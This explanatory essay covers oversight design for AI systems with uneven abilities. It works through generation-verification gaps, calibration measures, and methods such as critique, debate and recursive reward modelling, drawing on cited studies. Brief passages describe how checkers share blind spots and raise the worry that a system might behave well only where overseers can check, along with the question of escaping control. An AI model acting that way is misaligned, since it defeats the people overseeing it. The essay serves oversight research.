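# Designing oversight for AI systems with uneven abilities

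## Why uneven abilities make an AI system hard to oversee

Overseeing an AI system means deciding whether to accept what it produces. People can do this by reading the output when the work is simple enough, but AI systems now do much work that isn't. Researchers have therefore proposed methods, called scalable oversight (or amplified oversight), that use AI to help a weaker overseer judge the work of a stronger system. Every such method still needs a checker, which may be a person, an AI model, a test suite or a proof checker, to decide whether an output is right. Very uneven abilities make oversight harder because a system can excel at a kind of work without having any skill at checking it.

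*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a clear example from research mathematics, in which Q. Tang tried to prove a 2022 conjecture of Kamnitzer with AI. The conjecture says that the Mirković–Vilonen basis and the theta basis, which are constructed in quite different ways, coincide. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed it. OSVerify, a separate program that looks for errors in proofs, then found a major one. GPT-6 Pro repaired the argument, and ChatGPT and Codex reviewed the new version three more times without finding any errors. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

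Much the same happened with the Manin constant, a whole number that mathematicians attach to certain elliptic curves. *On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) proves, with AI assistance, a conjecture more than fifty years old that this number is always 1 or −1. Twelve rounds of checking by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex running GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found a mistake that affected three parts of the argument and proposed a repair for each.

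These cases are limited evidence because Liu helped build OSVerify and chose which cases to present. OSVerify also breaks a proof into pieces and examines each suspected error separately, so its success may owe more to this procedure than to the underlying model, and the cases don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is a better referee than GPT-6 Astra. AI-written proofs are not generally unsound, either. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, all missed by OpenAI's internal review, but the main conclusions survived correction. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten other OpenAI results and found no surviving confirmed error of substance in a principal result. Still, models that can draft research-level proofs approved proofs with real errors, and asking them again did not help.

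The errors can also be simple. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of 722 AI-written manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

### What "jagged" means

This unevenness is usually called "jagged", a term that goes back to Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who described a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023 after a field experiment with management consultants. The observation is older. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that basic perception was much harder for computers than some tasks of high-level reasoning.

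Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, give the term a more exact meaning. People are uneven too, so the Google DeepMind team measures a model against a human population, task by task:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the model's score on a task, μ is the average human score and σ is the standard deviation among people. The team caps z at a limit such as ±3 so that one score far above the human average doesn't dominate the rest. A capability profile is jagged if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one. It is smooth if the model has the same strengths and weaknesses as people, or is better than people by the same margin at everything.

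In the paper's worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human expert average on competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro scored above the average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47. The paper defines a jaggedness index as the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across tasks, and this index fell from 1.50 to 0.91 between the two models. With only two tasks, the example shows little beyond how the index is calculated.

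A profile of a model's abilities can mislead overseers because it covers only the tasks that someone thought to include. "Mathematics" in such a profile nearly always means solving problems, so checking other people's solutions would need a separate row. Without that row, a model's abilities could look even when its ability to write solutions differs greatly from its ability to check them.

A journal editor sends a proof to somebody who has proved similar theorems, reasonably assuming that a person who can prove them can also check them. That assumption is less reliable for AI systems, whose failures are also hard to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the errors as local and opaque, meaning that a user can get a clear, correct answer to one question and a confident, wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. A good track record on one kind of question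 is therefore poor evidence of how the system will do on similar ones.

### Four abilities that pass for one

Being "good at mathematics" can mean at least four abilities that an overseer might rely on. Most benchmarks measure the ability to produce an answer, which is also what news coverage focuses on.

Telling right from wrong means judging an answer that already exists. A checker can fail by approving a wrong output (a false acceptance) or by rejecting or flagging a right one (a false alarm). Both rates matter, since a checker that rejects everything has no false acceptances. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, the paper that introduced OSVerify, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an AI model judge solutions to competition problems and allowed it to reject at most 5% of the valid ones. They chose a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate a checker judging work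 too hard for it. On problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, single verdicts from the model were useless under that limit, because the only rule that met it was to accept every solution. On another set, Hard2Verify, single verdicts rejected about 54% of the invalid solutions.

A system's generation-verification gap is the difference between how well it produces answers and how well it tells right answers from wrong ones. Which ability is stronger varies between models. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound, compared models' accuracy in answering with their skill at spotting faulty reasoning steps. Models that were better at one were generally better at the other, but Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered fairly well and was bad at spotting faulty steps, while two small Gemma models were decent at spotting them but had middling accuracy in their answers.

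*Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, reports a result that seems to contradict the mathematical cases. It asked each model to choose between the true answer and one of the model's own answers that had scored poorly. All the reasoning models could reject their own mistakes. The paper suggests that historical imitation may be easier to judge than to do. The format probably matters as well, because a model facing a forced choice has the right answer in front of it, whereas a referee sees one proof and has nothing to compare it with.

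Explaining a flaw means finding where an output goes wrong and describing the fault so that someone else can confirm it. A model that does this is a critic. A bare verdict of "wrong" does little to help people who can't judge the work, because they can't judge the verdict either.

Finding a flaw is much harder than confirming one. Nie and colleagues had the same model judge whole solutions and specific proposed errors. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a checker rates a randomly chosen faulty case as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one, where 0.5 is guessing. On research-level problems, the model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on proposed errors.

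In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026), an economist had several models examine published proofs, including one from a 1985 paper by Jean Tirole that contained an error. The models' first response was always that Tirole's proof was correct. The error was found only because the economist already knew which part to ask about. ChatGPT Pro then produced a valid counterexample and a neater corrected proof. This is one researcher's experience with a handful of papers, but the models handled the algebra without trouble and had difficulty locating the error.

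The remaining ability is knowing how sure to be. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) distinguishes this from a ranking sense of the word, in which a model need only be more confident about the answers it gets right. Suppose a model is right half the time, and states 95% confidence in every right answer and 90% in every wrong one. It ranks its answers perfectly, but its percentages don't match how often it is right. An overseer could use these confidence levels to decide which outputs to check first, but not which ones are safe to leave unchecked.

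*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which language models stated confidence of 80 to 100% almost regardless of whether they were right. Most of that research tested models from 2023 to 2025, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones.

### What the oversight methods ask of a checker

Most scalable oversight methods assume that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Leike (2023) used the example of a large code base in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to alignment researchers. A person who would never find a subtle bug unaided can often confirm it once an assistant points out the line and the input that triggers it. The methods differ in how much of the checking they assign to AI.

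In direct human review, a person reads the system's output and rates it without help. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, uses such ratings to train a model. The reviewer has to tell right from wrong in the time available. When a system produces thousands of outputs a day, the reviewer can run out of time to check outputs they are well able to judge.

With AI critique, an AI critic points out possible flaws and a person decides whether they are real. This makes the person's job easier, because confirming a flaw is easier than finding one, but a flaw that the critic misses will probably stay hidden.

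Recursive critique is meant for cases where a person can't judge either a model's output or a critique of it. Another model critiques the critique, and this repeats until a claim is small enough for the person to settle. Each model in the chain must be able to find flaws in the text it receives, and spotting a mistake in a critique of a proof may be a different skill from spotting one in the proof.

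Recursive reward modelling builds the assistants that help people evaluate AI outputs in stages. At each stage, a reward model learns to score outputs as its evaluators would, and developers then train another system to earn high scores. In Leike's description, people judge level-one tasks alone, level-two tasks with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, and so on. From level two up, the evaluators need to know that they can trust the assistant's checking on the specific task.

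In a debate, AI systems argue against each other before a judge, the person or model that gives the final verdict. The opponent has a reason to look for the flaw in a bad argument, so the judge doesn't have to find it, but the judge must still recognise which side's case is sound. A member of Leike's audience suggested handling physicists' claims about quantum gravity the same way, by getting two physicists to argue with each other.

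In consultancy, one AI argues for its answer with no opponent, so the judge has to find any flaw alone. Researchers compare debate with consultancy to see how much the opponent helps.

### Why a single scale misleads

Researchers have mostly described these methods using a single scale of ability, on which the overseer is "weaker" and the system "stronger". Leike's talk, for example, opens with a chart of task difficulty against AI progress. As AI progresses, systems can do harder tasks, but the difficulty that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. The levels of recursive reward modelling also form a single scale, with each level relying on the one below.

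Describing each party's ability with a single number is fine as a sketch, and it explains why direct human review stops being enough. But it assumes that the stronger party is stronger at everything, including checking. A system with uneven abilities needs a separate number for each ability, and two parties often can't be ranked overall because each is stronger at some things. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) argues more generally that a single scalar notion of intelligence captures such unevenness badly.

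Suppose model A solves 90 of 100 problems and catches 40% of wrong solutions, while model B solves 60 and catches 80%, with no more false alarms than A. If A writes all the answers, 10 are wrong. A would miss 6 of those as reviewer, and B would miss only 2. A designer who ranks models by problems solved will pick A for both jobs, even though B is the better reviewer, because a single ranking can't capture both abilities.

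When a critic's blind spot hides a flaw, the person relying on the critic gets the same clean report they would get for a flawless output, so the failure is easy to miss. In a debate between two copies of one model, both may overlook the same false step, leaving the judge unaware of it. Leike recognized part of this problem in 2023. The code-base example depended on the assistant being "perfect at finding all the bugs", and Leike called knowing when to trust the assistant a core open problem. Leike also worried that a system might know a task's level better than its overseers do and behave well only where they could check.

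How misleading the single scale is has to be measured, and it will vary by field. The abilities to produce work and to check it tend to rise together, as the audio models showed, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that jaggedness may be a passing phase on the way to more general systems. It was still present in the autumn of 2026, when models that could draft research-level proofs were still approving faulty ones.

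No standard procedure exists for designing oversight around a jagged profile. The published findings do suggest an order of work, although some steps have many experiments behind them and others rest on one small study:

1. Measure the system's strengths, its weaknesses and its confidence separately, field by field.
2. Find where it produces work that it cannot check.
3. Choose checkers that make different mistakes from the system and from each other.
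4. Set up critiques, and critiques of those critiques where people can't judge the first round.
5. Add a debate where an opponent would help the judge.
6. Divide the checking between people and AI according to who is expected to judge each case better.
7. Test the whole arrangement on outputs with known flaws before relying on it.

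## Measuring the system's strengths, weaknesses and confidence

Morris and colleagues propose using z-scores, which put very different tasks on one scale by measuring how many standard deviations a model scores above or below the human average. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, people averaged 6.24 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.20, a z-score of 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points. The model scored 41%, a z-score of −1.02.

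A chart of these scores, with one bar per task, is a jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, reduces the profile to one number, the standard deviation of the z-scores:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the model's capped z-score on task i, and z̄ is the average of those scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average of 1.99 and −1.02 is 0.485. Each score is 1.505 from that average, so J is about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, which average 1.38, so its J is 0.91. The newer model's scores are more even because it improved much more at visual puzzles than at mathematics.

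With only two tasks, J is just half the difference between the two scores. The comparison groups also seem to differ, since the paper calls the people in the mathematics baseline experts but doesn't use that word for the people who did the puzzles. Some of the unevenness may therefore come from the choice of people.

J could help researchers track whether successive models are becoming more even, but it is of little use to an overseer. A model that scored 1.99 on the puzzles and −1.02 in mathematics would also have a J of 1.50, but its overseers would need to worry about completely different work. A model that was equally bad at everything would have a J of 0. The cap also loses information. With a limit of 3, a model 10 standard deviations above people counts the same as one 3 above, although people would probably find the stronger model's work much harder to check. A model with a low J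 isn't necessarily safer, either. Morris and colleagues point out that a very jagged system may depend on people to fill its gaps, which arguably makes it less likely to escape their control than a smooth one.

A model that writes excellent proofs but approves faulty ones could still have a low J if nobody tested it on checking proofs.

### A table of fields and abilities

A designer needs the whole profile, which covers four abilities: producing answers, telling right from wrong, explaining flaws and knowing how sure to be. The table below shows what this might look like for model A from the earlier example, which solves 90 of 100 problems and catches 40% of wrong solutions. Each ability has its own column, except telling right from wrong, which has two because a checker can accept wrong answers or reject right ones. All the numbers are invented.

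| Field | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs approved | Right outputs rejected | Flaws found and explained | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | 90% | 60% | 5% | 30% | 0.12 |
| Python code | 85% | 15% | 8% | 75% | 0.04 |
| Contract review | 70% | 25% | 20% | 60% | 0.20 |

Model A is best at producing proofs and worst at checking them, so somebody who saw only the column of correct outputs would trust it most in the field where it is the worst reviewer. The designer then fills in the same table for every possible checker, including people. The designer should test human reviewers under the time limits they will have in practice, since a mathematician with a week per proof can catch errors they would miss in twenty minutes.

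AI checkers also need to be tested as they will be used. Morris and colleagues distinguish between the model and the system around it, which may include search engines, calculators and a particular interface. These additions can change performance a lot. OSVerify, for example, found errors that stronger models had missed, possibly because of its procedure.

Morris and colleagues consider building a profile's rows from cognitive abilities such as memory and reasoning, practical skills such as coding, or the tasks people actually use AI for. Cognitive frameworks have a manageable ten to twenty categories, but practical skills are easier for an overseer to use because they more closely match the work being reviewed, such as a contract or a piece of code. Lists of practical skills can be very long, though, and the European Commission's has about 14,000. A sensible compromise is to start with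 the fields in which the system will work and split a row whenever errors cluster in one part of it.

The checking columns take more work to fill than the production column because they require wrong outputs. If a system is right 90% of the time, a designer has to collect about 500 outputs to get 50 wrong ones, and an expert has to identify them. Even then, a catch rate of 40% measured on 50 wrong outputs has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Planting errors in correct outputs takes less work, although planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

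Published results can help with the production column. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an overall capability index, and also calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 in software, so GPT-6 Astra was weaker at software despite its better overall score. Such differences can last for several generations of models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models had been better at software than their overall scores suggested across most generations. They had also been worse at mathematics, though that gap was within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

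These scores compare models with each other, not with people, on an arbitrary scale where Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An overseer therefore can't tell from a score of 170 in mathematics whether a human mathematician could check the work. The score may not predict performance on the overseer's own tasks either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that top Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

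### Why users meet weak spots more often than the average suggests

The economist Joshua Gans describes another problem with averages in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He models all possible tasks as points along a line. The AI has the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so it is reliable close to a known point and unreliable in the middle of a long gap. Users can't see where the known points are.

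Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose pylons stand for the known points. Suppose the spans between pylons alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but somebody crossing the bridge spends 20% of the walk on short spans and 80% on long ones. The average span they experience is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It happens because long gaps take up more of the line, so a randomly chosen task is more likely to fall into one. In general, the experienced gap is the average gap multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. On the bridge, the standard deviation is 3 and the average is 5, so CV is 0.6 and the multiplier is 1.36. If the known points fall completely at random, CV is 1 and the multiplier is 2. A benchmark that took one question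 from each gap would then give an average squared error half as large as the one users experience.

Gans treats scaling (more data, computing power and engineering effort) as adding known points, like adding pylons to a bridge. If the density of pylons doubles, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and the average span a walker experiences falls from 6.8 to 3.4 metres. The bridge is much safer, but people still spend 80% of the walk on the long spans. This may be why people keep running into surprising failures while benchmark scores improve.

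In the model, calibration means that users can see how reliable the AI is on the task in front of them. A walker who can't tolerate an average span above 6 metres should refuse to cross the bridge if the pylons are hidden, because the experienced average is 6.8. If the pylons are visible, the walker can cross only the short spans, so the bridge becomes useful without any new pylons.

Gans compares the value of scale and calibration using a reliability ratio, R, defined as the largest squared error a user can tolerate on a task divided by the average squared error that users experience. A user who can't see the weak spots gets an average benefit of 1 − 1/R from relying on the AI for everything, compared with 0 for not using it, so they should adopt the AI only if R is at least 1.

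Below that threshold, scale and calibration are complements. A slightly better model is worth nothing to users who still won't adopt it, but it has some value to users who can tell which cases it handles reliably. Above the threshold, scale and calibration become substitutes, because users already rely on the AI for everything and gain less from knowing where it is weak as it gets more reliable.

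R also depends on the stakes. The same system might be well above the threshold for drafting emails and well below it for calculating drug doses, where the tolerable error is much smaller. So if the model is right, designers should put most of their effort into measuring confidence in high-stakes fields. They also shouldn't expect users to find the weak spots through experience, because the paper finds that users learn slowly this way when there are many kinds of task.

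Gans doesn't test this theory on data from real users. The inspection paradox also depends on tasks falling evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about familiar subjects that the training data covers well, they will meet weak spots less often than the model predicts. A designer can estimate how often users will meet weak spots by drawing test cases from the system's real workload instead of taking one per topic. Gans also suggests reporting the worst results by group of tasks alongside the average.

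### Measuring confidence

A system is perfectly calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, 70% of those it gives with 70% confidence are right, and so on. The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the weighted average gap between confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into bins by confidence:

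ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence, of which 85% are right, and 40 answers with 70% confidence, of which 75% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. A perfectly calibrated system has an ECE of 0.

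A good overall ECE can hide a bad field. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, all with 90% confidence. Of these, 790 come from a field where it is right 98% of the time and 210 from a field where it is right 60% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

0.79 × 98% + 0.21 × 60% ≈ 90%.

The overall ECE is therefore almost exactly 0, although the system is underconfident by 8 points in one field and overconfident by 30 in the other. An overseer who believed the 90% figure would expect about 21 errors among the 210 answers from the weak field, but there would be 84. The overall figure also holds only for this mix of work. If the weak field grew to half of all cases, the accuracy of answers given with 90% confidence would fall to 79%, without any change in the system.

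Calibration does vary this much in practice, at least in small models. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) asked models to state their confidence on four sets of questions and found these calibration errors:

| Questions | Llama 3.2-3B | Gemma 2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science; unrelated to ARC-AGI) | 0.095 | 0.082 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.106 | 0.194 |
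| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 0.218 | 0.549 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.372 | 0.267 |

Both models were best calibrated on school science, but Llama was worst calibrated on misconceptions and Gemma on arithmetic, so a designer couldn't have predicted one model's weakest field from the other's results. Llama's stated confidence on misconceptions was misleading because it tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Its AUROC, here the chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one, was 0.301, while random guessing would give 0.5.

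Calibration error also depends on how researchers obtain the model's confidence. The same paper measured the probability the model gave to its own answer being true, instead of asking it to state a percentage. This cut Llama's calibration error on the misconceptions from 0.372 to 0.089, but raised it slightly on school science, from 0.095 to 0.117. A calibration figure is therefore only useful if confidence is measured the same way when the system is in use.

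Some evidence suggests that field matters less than this. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4.1, on three increasingly specialised sets of questions. Every model became less accurate as the questions became more specialised, but its Calibration-AUC score stayed about the same. Despite its name, Calibration-AUC measures only how well a model's confidence ranks its answers, so the result doesn't show that 90% confidence corresponds to the same accuracy in every field.

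Larger models may also be less affected by subject matter. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models put probabilities into words. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 (higher is better) on describing how likely an event was, and changing the subject hardly affected its score. Other models' scores did change with the subject, but in no consistent pattern. No model scored above 0.40 on describing how uncertain an estimate was. Communicating a known probability is easier than knowing how likely one's own answer is to be right, so even the 0.96 is only indirect evidence about an overseer's problem.

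For more recent models, the hallucination rate is a useful measure of whether they admit to not knowing. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra on its knowledge benchmark, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also slightly more accurate, so it didn't achieve the lower rate simply by refusing to answer.

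None of these studies gives calibration errors by field for the strongest models of late 2026. Until somebody publishes them, a designer should assume that calibration differs between fields and measure it in each one.

The designer also needs to measure confidence in verdicts separately from confidence in answers. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) tested AI checkers on finding errors in reports of medical scans. All of them gave mostly probabilities close to 0 or 1. This confidence was justified for small specialised models with at least six layers, which had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only about 0.03. A four-layer version had an ECE of 0.165, and the general-purpose Gemma and Llama models were also often wrong when they were nearly certain. An overseer couldn't have told the reliable checkers from the unreliable ones by their confidence.

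Training a model for a field doesn't guarantee that it will perform better in that field. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, a general version of Llama outperformed a version trained on medicine at two tasks involving medical jargon. The two models also differed sharply in calibration. This comparison covers only one pair of fairly small models, but it is a good reason to test a "medical" checker before choosing it over a general one.

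When a system's confidence is wrong in a consistent way, a designer can correct it. In the earlier example, the overseer could read "90%" as 98% in the strong field and as 60% in the weak one. Using the strong field's correction in both would make the weak field's error larger, because the overseer would read "90%" as 98% when only 60% of those answers are right. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) tests this for AI judges by fitting corrections in some fields and applying them to another. Designers can run the same test on their own systems before reusing a correction in a new field.

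In that study, two of the small judges gave no readable verdict in 44 and 46 of 320 cases, respectively. The researchers had decided beforehand to score such cases as 0.5. Other choices would have produced different calibration figures, so a designer should record how often judges give no readable verdict and how the calculation treats those cases.

ECE also works best for single answers, but much AI work now consists of long chains of actions. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that the standard measures come from classification, where a system chooses one label. An AI agent repeatedly decides whether to act, look for more evidence, check its work or ask for help. It could be well calibrated about its final answer and still be far too confident about an earlier step, such as deleting a file it thinks nobody needs. Designers should therefore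 record an agent's confidence at important decisions as well as at the end.

### Will the unevenness last?

A table of abilities goes out of date as models improve, and researchers disagree about whether designers will need one for long. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, gives several reasons to expect AI to stay uneven:

- Developers can train models very effectively on tasks with answers that are easy to verify, such as mathematics and code, but not on tasks like business strategy.
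- Some work depends on context that is hard to give to a model, such as which colleague to ask when a university's official guidance is out of date.
- Some settings involve adversaries who try to make the AI fail.
- Some work is physical, or partly physical.

The point about verification matters most for oversight. If training works best where answers are easy to check, AI systems will tend to be weakest in the fields where overseers also struggle most to tell good work from bad.

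Theoretical work gives some support to this view. In Gans's model, scaling makes every gap shorter without making the gaps more equal. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* also predicts that scaling alone need not remove unevenness. However, it adds that some weaknesses may persist because training has neglected them, and developers could fix those by changing the training.

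The opposing view is that general progress will make the weak spots unimportant. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, by Ethan Mollick, describes the writer Tomas Pueyo's argument that human abilities are mostly fixed while AI is improving quickly, so AI could end up better than any person even at the things it is relatively bad at. Toner describes another version, in which AI systems learn to do AI research and fix their own weaknesses. Morris and colleagues expect unevenness to last but allow for the same possibility.

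Visual and abstract puzzles show how quickly a weakness can disappear. According to Margondai and colleagues, the best AI systems scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the puzzles in the Gemini example, when it came out in 2025. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later version in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model kept track of objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. A list of weaknesses that had included abstract puzzles since 2025 would have been badly out of date.

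Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on some benchmarks but worse on others. It scored lower on a test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations and on one coding benchmark, where it got 68% against Sol's 72%. Mollick expects AI's abilities to stay uneven, and thinks progress will come in sudden jumps as developers concentrate on whatever is holding a system back.

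The two sides are partly talking about different things. Pueyo's argument compares AI with people, and could turn out to be right even if each system's own abilities stay very uneven. Outperforming people would not be enough for oversight, because a system that was better than every person at both writing and checking proofs could still make errors too subtle for it to find, and people would be even less able to find them. A designer would still need separate columns for producing and checking.

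If unevenness lasts, designers will have to keep measuring because the weak spots will move. If it is temporary, they can eventually measure less, but for now old results will go out of date especially fast. In either case, designers can repeat the measurements whenever the model, its tools, its instructions or the mix of work changes. A change in the mix of work can ruin the overall calibration by itself. A fixed yearly review would be too slow. Margondai and colleagues found that AI systems had repeatedly gone from well below expert level to matching or passing it in one to two years, and a single new release can reverse the ranking of two models in a field.

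Test results from different times may not be comparable. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found that new versions of benchmarks did not always keep the same scale and that testing procedures changed over time. For example, Lee's breakdown gave Claude Fable 5.1 an overall score of 164 on Epoch AI's index, but by late October Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the same model at 166, probably because Epoch had added new results and recalculated the index. A designer who changes a test should therefore run the old system on the new version as well. Otherwise the designer might mistake an easier set of questions for an improvement in the system, and relax the checks on a field where the system is as weak as before.

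## Finding where the system cannot check what it produces

For some problems, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding it. A hard Sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking the finished grid takes 27 quick looks, one for each row, column and box. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes trial and error, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Each answer is a short certificate, meaning evidence that anyone can check quickly without knowing where it came from.

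NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly. If the two classes differ, as most computer scientists believe, some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find.

Much of the work people want from AI comes without a certificate, meaning evidence that makes a correct answer easy to verify. An input that crashes a program proves the program has a bug, but one successful run doesn't prove it has none. A proof in ordinary prose leaves out steps that the reader has to fill in, unlike a formal proof, which a computer can check line by line. A research plan or a chart gives a checker even less evidence. For work like this, a designer has to measure whether checking is easier than producing the work for a particular system.

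### Putting a number on the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap by how much a system's answers improve when a checker filters them. A model generates many answers, a checker scores each one, and the researchers discard the answers with low scores. The gap is the rise in average quality:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that generates answers, g is the checker, and û_g is the checker's score. The function w turns scores into weights, for example 1 for "keep" and 0 for "discard", so f[w(û_g)] stands for the answers that remain. J is their average quality, which is accuracy when every answer is right or wrong. If f and g are the same model, the gap measures how much the model can improve its answers by checking them itself.

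Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right. When checking its own answers, it approves 54 of the right ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 approved answers, 54 are right, so accuracy rises from 60% to about 82%, a gap of about 22 percentage points.

If p is the share of right answers, a the share of right answers approved and b the share of wrong answers approved, then

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / [pa + (1 − p)b].

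A positive gap is a low bar for oversight, because the gap is positive whenever a is larger than b, meaning the checker approves right answers more often than wrong ones. Model A from the earlier table has a positive gap even though it approves 60% of faulty proofs. It writes correct proofs 90% of the time and approves 95% of correct proofs, so filtering raises its accuracy from 90% to 93.4%.

Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room for improvement. A model that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. The relative gap is 55% in the first example and 34% for model A if we treat all the answers as answers to one question. With many questions, the researchers calculate the ratio for each question and average the results.

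They measured these gaps in several families of open models, mostly on mathematics, with 128 answers per question. The smallest models had a zero or negative gap with nearly every method of checking, even though they got some answers right. For some methods, the relative gap grew steadily as training compute increased. When one model generated answers and another checked them, better checkers widened the gap and better generators narrowed it. A designer who upgrades the generator but keeps the old checker can therefore expect the checker to add less. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these patterns are more useful now than the exact figures.

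### Three cases

One number per field can't tell a designer where the checking fails. It helps to look separately at the tasks the system can solve and the tasks it can't, which gives three cases:

- Checking is easier and reliable if the system catches wrong outputs even on tasks it can't solve.
- Checking is no easier if the system catches wrong outputs on tasks it can solve but misses them on tasks it can't.
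- Producing outruns checking if the system misses wrong outputs even on tasks it can solve.

This sorting combines findings from separate studies, so it is a working tool and not an established result. A field can also contain more than one case, as factual knowledge does.

### Facts: checking usually comes first

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how models learn to state and check facts. They invented 150 facts to control exactly what each model had seen. One was that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each fact, and repeatedly tested whether the models could name the cure and judge a cure proposed to them.

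All the models learned to check answers before they learned to produce them. At some points, a model could judge proposed answers well above chance but almost never produce the right one. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly.

The team then tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models on real facts from 2002 to 2024: closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The models could neither state nor check the most obscure facts. If a fact had somewhat more coverage, they could check it but not state it, and if it was well covered, they could do both. They couldn't do both for lottery numbers from any year. So a designer can't treat "factual questions" as one field, because the advantage of checking depends on how much people have written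 about the subject.

*Mind the Gap* seems to contradict this, because most of its models could not improve their own answers to information-retrieval questions by checking them. The results may differ because Davidson and colleagues mainly tested candidate answers that somebody else might propose, while Song and colleagues tested the models' own answers. A model that wrongly believes a film came out in 1994 will answer "1994" and then approve "1994", although it might correctly reject "1987". An overseer who wants a system to review its own work should therefore test it on its own mistakes. Song and colleagues also found that most models gained nothing from self-checking on reasoning tasks beyond their abilities, as one would expect if checking an answer is no easier than producing it.

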